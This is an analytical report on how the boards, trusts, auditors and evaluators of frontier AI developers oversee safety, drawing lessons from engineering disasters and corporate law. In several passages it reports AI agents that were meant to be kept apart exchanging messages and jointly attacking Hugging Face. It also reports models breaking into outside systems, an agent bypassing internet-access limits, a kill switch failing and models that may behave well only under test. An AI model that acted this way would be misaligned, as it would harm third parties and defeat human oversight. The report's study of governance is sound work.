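| Person | Position | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Chair of the trust | Heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
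| Richard Fontaine | Trustee | Heads a national security research institute |
| Ben Bernanke | Trustee | Economist, former head of the US central bank |
| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee | Astrophysicist, former dean of science at Harvard |
| Reed Hastings | Director elected by the trust | Co-founder of Netflix |
| Chris Liddell | Director elected by the trust | Former finance chief of Microsoft |
| Vas Narasimhan | Director elected by the trust | Doctor and drug company executive |
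| Dario Amodei | Director and chief executive | AI researcher and co-founder |
| Daniela Amodei | Chair of the board and president | Co-founder |
| Yasmin Razavi | Director elected by investors | Venture capital investor |

One of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October, so the trust had elected only half of the sitting directors. According to loops, the chief executive breaks ties. Until the trust filled the seat, its directors could not outvote management and the investors' director.

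The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to elect directors willing to do so. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can also block important decisions, but that Anthropic has not disclosed the rules governing it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI who read the whole filing, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust, like OpenAI's board in 2023, would struggle against a united management and staff.

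Anthropic's *Form S-1* describes the trustees as experts in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The current four cover the other three fields better than AI safety. Stubbs uses AI daily in his research and belongs to a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence, but he is best known for studying the expansion of the universe. Christiano, the AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's committee, was an original Anthropic trustee and left in 2024 for a government post. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

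The trustees can partly make up for this by consulting others. They receive regular safety briefings from the company, may request an outside review of its risk reports, and approve the choice of reviewers. The power to approve reviewers would have been useful at Muskrat Falls, where the managers hired the engineers who checked them. The board also has a safety and risk committee that includes Narasimhan and Liddell, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Narasimhan comes from an industry where companies cannot sell a product until a regulator has approved the evidence that it is safe.

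Anthropic says in its announcement of Bernanke's appointment that the trustees hold no shares in the company and are independent of its management and investors (Anthropic, 2026). But in August 2026 another trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he had been lenient, but a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to avoid conflict with its managers.

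The trust's hardest decisions may concern money. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing, with nearly $70 billion due within a year (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). A long pause would leave the company paying for computers without the revenue it expected from new models. British Columbia's government faced a similar difficulty when Site C's foundations proved weak.

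### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose directors also supervise Google's search, advertising and cloud computing businesses. They therefore have to divide their time between AI safety and much else, as BP's directors did with refinery safety. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also chairs its board and controls most of the shareholder votes, so the other directors can question him but have little chance of removing him. Elon Musk's xAI now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX, and operates as SpaceXAI. SpaceX's board has to oversee launches and satellites as well as AI models.

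### What twelve companies had promised by 2025

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve developers published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation SaferAI, graded all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The researchers gave each company a percentage on each criterion and weighted these to produce an overall score.

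Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest with 8. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice in any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion. No company led on every criterion, so this figure, 54 per cent, was higher than any company's own score and three times the median.

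The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20 per cent and the best practices combined would have scored 75 per cent. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most also scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk, a post that only Anthropic described in any detail. Many frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for important decisions, such as whether to pause development, and often did not make clear who could veto a decision.

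The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a company could score well by making detailed promises it didn't keep, and one with a careful board would score badly if its document was short. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and that the grading involved judgement. They also accept that low scores may be natural when a young industry is compared with much older ones.

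The grades are partly out of date. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported that month. The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board and Christiano's appointment at OpenAI have since strengthened supervision at both companies, at least formally.

### Who noticed the breaches of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI established only four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August.

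METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated how the agents had behaved. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. There was plenty of evidence, but nobody at OpenAI put it together in time, just as Washington's transit authority had recorded each faulty wheelset without noticing the trend. Because management did not yet have a warning to pass on, even a committee of AI researchers could not have acted on one.

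According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. The public therefore learned of the first breach at least three months after that test. Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September. Anthropic announced these breaches itself, which counts in its favour, but its first announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face had drawn attention to the danger.

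Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and had suspended riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after an agent bypassed limits on its internet access. It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests.

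The companies presented these pauses as their own decisions, and their boards' part in them is less clear. By 10 September Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI had not answered journalists' questions about his position, according to 凤凰网. His committee may have demanded the August pause, approved it or merely heard about it. The dates when the two companies' directors first learned of the breaches do not appear to be public either. Boeing's shareholders learned such dates only because they could inspect the company's records.

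David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency for part of his three years at OpenAI, blames the company's habits more than any single failure. He argued after leaving that it fixes safety problems only once they have emerged. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he also pointed to a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. The pauses fit his description, since each followed an incident or a bad test result. But the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a test before release can prevent a problem from reaching customers.

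### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an account by a law firm. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

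1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and prevents them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both the internal team and the outsiders, and makes sure that management deals with the problems they find.

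The fourth layer would give directors the second reporting route that most of the boards in the engineering cases lacked. If the auditor's report reached Kolter's committee directly, management could not remove awkward passages first. But the accord does not create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to develop standards, but for now each can choose its own auditor and decide how thorough the audit is.

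### The evaluators inside OpenAI

Before the accord, on 12 September, Amodei had made a stronger promise that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its employees. Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. They will test four claims: that training has not encouraged such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. A non-specialist director can follow claims this specific and ask whether the evidence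 supports each one.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

Talking to staff will be more difficult. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say if OpenAI refuses to confirm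 something.

OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. These points are reasonable for a first attempt, and companies have secrets to protect. But at the Texas City refinery and in the Pike River mine, ordinary staff knew the most about the danger, and employees may decide to say nothing if they must first come to the company's attention.

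### What is binding

OpenAI says the evaluators fulfil its commitments under the accord, but Mowshowitz argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's earlier pledge. Nobody can enforce that pledge as a regulator enforces a licence. The table groups the main checks by how binding they are.

| Check | What it involves | Force |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Outside auditor and board committee | Voluntary |
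| Embedded evaluators | Access for outside researchers | Voluntary; contracts set the terms |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints the company's directors | Binding, under the 2025 restructuring |
| Anthropic's trust | Elects four of seven directors | Binding, under the company's charter |
| California's SB-53 | Large developers publish a safety framework | Binding |
| European Union's AI Act | Duties for developers of the most powerful general models | Binding |

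A binding rule may still be weak. Under SB-53 a developer writes its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that many of the frameworks they graded are so vague that it is unclear what would count as breaking them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Directors of Delaware companies such as Anthropic also have a legal duty to try to supervise, but as Boeing's shareholders discovered, a board can meet that duty without supervising well.

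The European law is more demanding about content. A developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which obliges it to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. Illinois goes further towards independent assurance by requiring audits by law. A company could not opt out of such a requirement without a legal penalty, as it could with the White House accord.

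## How far the engineering findings apply to AI developers

An inspector at Berlin's airport could check the smoke controls against a building code, but an auditor of an AI developer, even one working under Illinois's law, has few settled standards to apply. The boards are more similar, because an AI company's directors also supervise complicated technology part-time and under commercial pressure, and learn about it mainly from the managers they are judging.

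### Dependence on management's reports

Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that executives may tell directors only what they think the directors want to hear. Managers at an AI developer have a strong reason to conclude that a model is safe, because a pause would be extremely expensive. The staff who test a model during training are often the people who built it, a weakness similar to one in Ottawa's railway test.

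AI tests are also less reliable than many engineering tests. A smoke damper works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but a future model might detect a test and behave well only while it lasts. Schuett adds that developers may not test for some dangerous abilities at all, and that laboratory results may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary use. An honest manager could therefore give the board a wrong answer. At Pike River, a director could have learned about the methane by asking the miners, but at an AI developer there may be nobody who knows about the danger.

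Computer records could make supervision easier, since outside investigators can reconstruct what AI agents did from the messages they exchanged, provided the company keeps those messages. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* considers AI systems that can change their own code or training methods with little human review. If a company switches off permanent logs to make such a system faster, its managers have no records to audit and therefore no findings to report. A director without technical training could ask whether the company keeps logs that neither its staff nor its AI systems can alter.

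### Stopping a model that is already in use

Berlin's terminal stayed closed until the building authority gave permission, but an AI developer's staff may use a new model inside the company before its release. During that time, someone could steal the model, or an agent could do damage. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that outside checks largely leave out the risks of this internal use. A veto over release would come too late to prevent such harm. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, happened during a test.

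To have the same power as Berlin's building authority, a board or regulator would also need to approve internal use and perhaps some kinds of training. According to the Stanford Law School post, California's SB 53 requires large developers to periodically send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developers do not need the office's permission before that use begins.

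The pace of development makes approval harder. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. Even a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks, or roughly half that interval. A board that meets quarterly could easily find that management has replaced the model described in its last briefing papers.

In some ways an AI model is easier to control than a dam. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, although it cannot recall one that it has published for anyone to download. Frequent releases also give directors a chance to learn from mistakes, as long as no single failure is catastrophic. Hospital boards have the same chance, but an airport's board usually does not.

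An AI developer's staff may be a greater obstacle to board oversight than its technology. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, describes how stock market pressure can push a company away from its social aims. The usual remedy is to give the board more protection from shareholders, and both OpenAI and Anthropic tried versions of this. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that this remedy overlooks "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who stand to gain from the company's future profits and are hard to replace.

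This explains well why OpenAI's board could not keep Sam Altman out after dismissing him in 2023. It also suggests that a regulator's order might hold where a board's decision would not, because staff can escape their board by moving to a competitor, but the competitor may be subject to the same law.

### An internal audit team

Schuett proposes that AI developers set up an internal audit team, which most listed companies already have. The auditors work for the company but report to the board, not to the executives. A chief risk officer might tell directors that the risk from a new model is low. The head of internal audit would tell them how far to trust that statement, and might warn them that the method behind it is flawed.

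Such a team would mainly improve reporting, although it might also discover gaps. It could attend meetings where staff interpret test results, and check whether the company follows its published safety framework. It could also receive complaints. In Schuett's example, an engineer sees worrying behaviour in a model, but the engineer's manager threatens dismissal. The engineer could tell the auditors without revealing company secrets to outsiders, and the auditors could tell the board. This would avoid some of the difficulty OpenAI's outside evaluators have in talking to staff.

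Gomez and colleagues develop the proposal by asking what the auditors should examine and how often. They distinguish three subjects:

| Subject of the audit | A typical question | How long the findings stay useful |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Do its safeguards still work when someone tries to defeat them? | Briefly, because people keep finding new ways around them |
| The systems around it | Would staff notice a theft or an attack and contain it? | Longer, because these systems change more slowly |
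| Governance | Does bad news reach the board, and who can block a release? | Longest |

Governance audits are the cheapest kind and the easiest for a non-specialist board to follow, but they can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, an American credit reporting company, which had documented its risks and its procedures for handling incidents but left known software faults unrepaired. Hackers exploited those faults in 2017. An AI company could likewise have an excellent safety committee and poor safeguards.

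One proposal is for a mixed team, in which a permanent head of audit inside the company brings in outside specialists. Insiders can look at secret material, and outsiders make the results more credible. But outsiders may see little of the evidence. For example, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions.

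Schuett acknowledges that managers may find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and that few people know both AI and auditing. Audits would also cause delays. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws that would have taken more weeks or months to correct. Rushing a release can also be expensive. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

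There is no direct evidence yet that internal audit makes AI safer. Schuett cites studies from other industries in which internal audit was associated with stronger controls and less fraud, but fraud is a different problem from a model with unknown abilities. Adding auditors may achieve little if their task is too narrow. Microsoft's safety framework mentions independent internal audit, but Stelling and colleagues gave it only half marks on this point. They could not tell whether the auditors judged how well the controls worked or only whether staff followed the procedure.

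### An ethics board with defined powers

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) discusses a separate group that could advise the directors, review releases or commission outside tests and, depending on its powers, delay or veto a release. An ethics board that can only advise would help directors understand a risk, but it would need a veto to act if the directors did not.

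The record of advisory boards is poor. Google closed its AI advisory council a week after announcing it, because of opposition to some of the members. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board for about three years. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Members of NASA's safety panel had resigned in a similar protest in 2003.

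A company can give an ethics board the power to make binding decisions, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, which decides what may appear on Facebook and Instagram. But those decisions concern individual posts, and a veto over a new AI model could cost a developer far more. Schuett and colleagues also warn that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the ethics board to catch their mistakes.

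### A board committee with its own staff

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) want state law to require every AI start-up to have an AI safety committee on its board. The committee's three independent directors, all experts in AI safety, would review the company's safety rules and order regular audits. They take the idea from listed American companies, whose boards have committees for audit, pay and nominations.

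OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety committees, though not all the members are AI safety experts. Under Fan and Nguyen's proposal, the committee would get help from experts inside and outside the company. If the inside experts report to the head of research, the committee is still relying on management. If the committee hired its own technical staff, they could repeat a test or search the logs on its behalf. NASA's safety officials signed launch certificates without the means to do their own detailed analysis, and directors without their own technical staff would be in a similar position.

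A technical staff would mostly help the board understand problems, and could help it discover them if the staff could run its own tests. It would be expensive, and hard to recruit when the developers compete for the same people. Staff who stayed for years might become as used to the hazard as the managers are.

### A written safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company has to make the argument before it goes ahead. This puts the burden of proof on the people who say the system is safe, as the Columbia investigators wanted.

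The simplest argument that an AI model is safe is that it cannot do serious harm even if someone tries to misuse it. Gomez and colleagues say that developers have relied heavily on this argument, but that it is becoming weaker as models become more capable. Once a model could do serious harm, the developer must show that its safeguards work. Filters let some dangerous requests through and do not help once someone has stolen the model, so a convincing safety case would also have to cover security, monitoring and incident response.

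A safety case could help non-specialist directors understand what they are approving. They could ask which claim the whole argument depends on, what evidence would prove it wrong and who has checked it. The four claims that Apollo Research is testing at OpenAI could form part of a safety case. If the board refused to approve a release without one, the safety case would also affect the last step, action.

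The main weakness of a safety case is that the company writes it, and it may be as unrealistic as the safety report at Buncefield. Someone independent has to check it against the model and the way staff use the model, and check again whenever either changes.

### Experts or generalists

The argument for putting experts on the board is stronger at an AI developer than it was at Berlin's airport. Berlin's ministers could have asked the building authority whether the smoke controls met the rules. AI has few rules of that kind, so directors have to judge for themselves whether a test was any good. Fan and Nguyen also point to the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 because they thought it had repeatedly failed to address their concerns. People like them could have done more about those concerns on a committee with real powers.

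Critics can reply that the most important question is how much risk the public should have to accept. Experts can estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, but their technical training doesn't tell them whether that chance is acceptable. Schuett and colleagues note that AI companies are often remote from the people their systems affect most. A former judge or a public health official may be better at weighing those people's interests than a technical expert, and has less reason to be excited about AI. The Stanford Law School post similarly describes the board's job as requiring monitoring and reports rather than understanding how the system is built.

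The experts' independence is also in doubt. The developers employ many of the people who know how to test advanced models, and they commission tests from organisations such as METR. Having worked for a developer does not make someone lenient, as Paul Christiano's criticism of the industry shows. But a former employee may still own shares in the company, and a researcher may hope to get funding from it.

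Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, the trade body for investors in start-ups, list candidates for the safety committees on its website. The association would then help choose the people who check the companies its members finance. A public body could keep the list instead, and candidates could disclose their past employers, shares and research grants. Gomez and colleagues recommend a waiting period before staff audit controls they helped design, and a company could apply the same rule to its directors.

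Generalists do not automatically have public legitimacy either. Google's council failed because people objected to the members the company had chosen. Ottawa's councillors had been elected, which gave them a much stronger claim to represent the public, but officials still misled them. A mostly generalist board would need some experts to detect misleading answers, while a mostly expert board would need members who do not owe their careers to the industry. Both kinds of board rely on members who are willing to contradict management, which neither background guarantees.

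### What the Caremark duty would require

Delaware's Caremark duty requires only an honest attempt to supervise, so it would not settle whether experts or generalists should supervise AI. After the Blue Bell and Boeing cases, an AI company's directors probably have to set aside regular time for safety at board meetings and make management report serious problems. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026), which is about companies that adopt AI, stresses that a board cannot simply rely on whatever management decides to report about a "mission-critical" risk.

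AI safety may not count as such a risk. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* notes that Delaware's courts have given no clear test. The cases about ice cream and aircraft involved physical danger and established safety rules. SolarWinds, a software company, had a different kind of failure in 2020, when hackers used its updates to break into its customers' networks. The courts dismissed the shareholders' suit because it alleged no specific facts suggesting that the directors had acted in bad faith. They have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risks.

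SB 53 makes some safety work a legal obligation, which brings an AI developer's case closer to Blue Bell, though its directors might still argue that it resembles SolarWinds. The law's fines are small for a large developer, so its effect on directors' duties could matter more. According to the Stanford Law School post, however, missing a report to the state would not by itself prove bad faith.

The incidents of 2026 also make it harder for directors to say they had no warning. Pierluigi Matera, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), argues that directors can be at fault if they keep relying on a system after events have cast doubt on it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's directors would take a legal risk if they kept accepting management's assurances about such tests without asking for more evidence. Requesting and reading regular reports would probably protect them, as it protected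 Boeing's directors in their second case.

The duty also applies to executives. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers must watch for serious problems in their own area and report them to the board. An AI company's head of research could therefore be liable for deliberately keeping a warning from the directors, though shareholders would again have to show bad faith. The duty covers the step that failed most often in the engineering cases, which was passing warnings to the board.

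All of this is still a prediction, because no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI risk as of May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Such claims seldom reach trial. An $8 billion case against Meta's directors and officers in July 2025 was perhaps the first against a public company's director to do so, according to Yehonatan Shiman on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. People harmed by an AI model would need a different kind of claim, because any money from these suits goes to the company.

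### What public benefit status changes

Public benefit status helps the directors of OpenAI and Anthropic defend a costly delay, but it does little to force one. Lawfare argues that benefit corporations depend on statements of purpose, directors' duties and disclosure, and that a company interested mainly in profit could satisfy all three. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure Mandate* (2025), Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission, but Delaware's has no independent right to do so.

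Benefit corporation status may not last, either. Elon Musk's xAI was a Nevada benefit corporation but gave up that status. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) reports that xAI still claimed it in court in May 2025, before the change became public.

OpenAI's special conditions go further than public benefit corporation status alone. Before the 2025 restructuring, the campaign group Not For Private Gain objected that directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would not have to put OpenAI's mission first. The final agreement requires directors to do so, but only on safety and security.

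Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, think a company can give the independent guardians of its mission too much freedom. Their example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose sale to Unilever left an independent board in charge of its social mission. In their view, the board harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what it intended. They prefer Anthropic's arrangement, in which a trust elects directors but a large enough majority of stockholders can abolish the trust and remove those directors.

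Their concern is reasonable, because a board that nobody can remove may be incompetent as well as independent. But investors could also use the power of removal against trustees who were right to stop a profitable model. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats the profit motive as the greater danger, and OpenAI's experience in 2023 is stronger evidence for that view than a dispute at an ice cream company is for the opposite view. The conditions on OpenAI could also weaken. Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.
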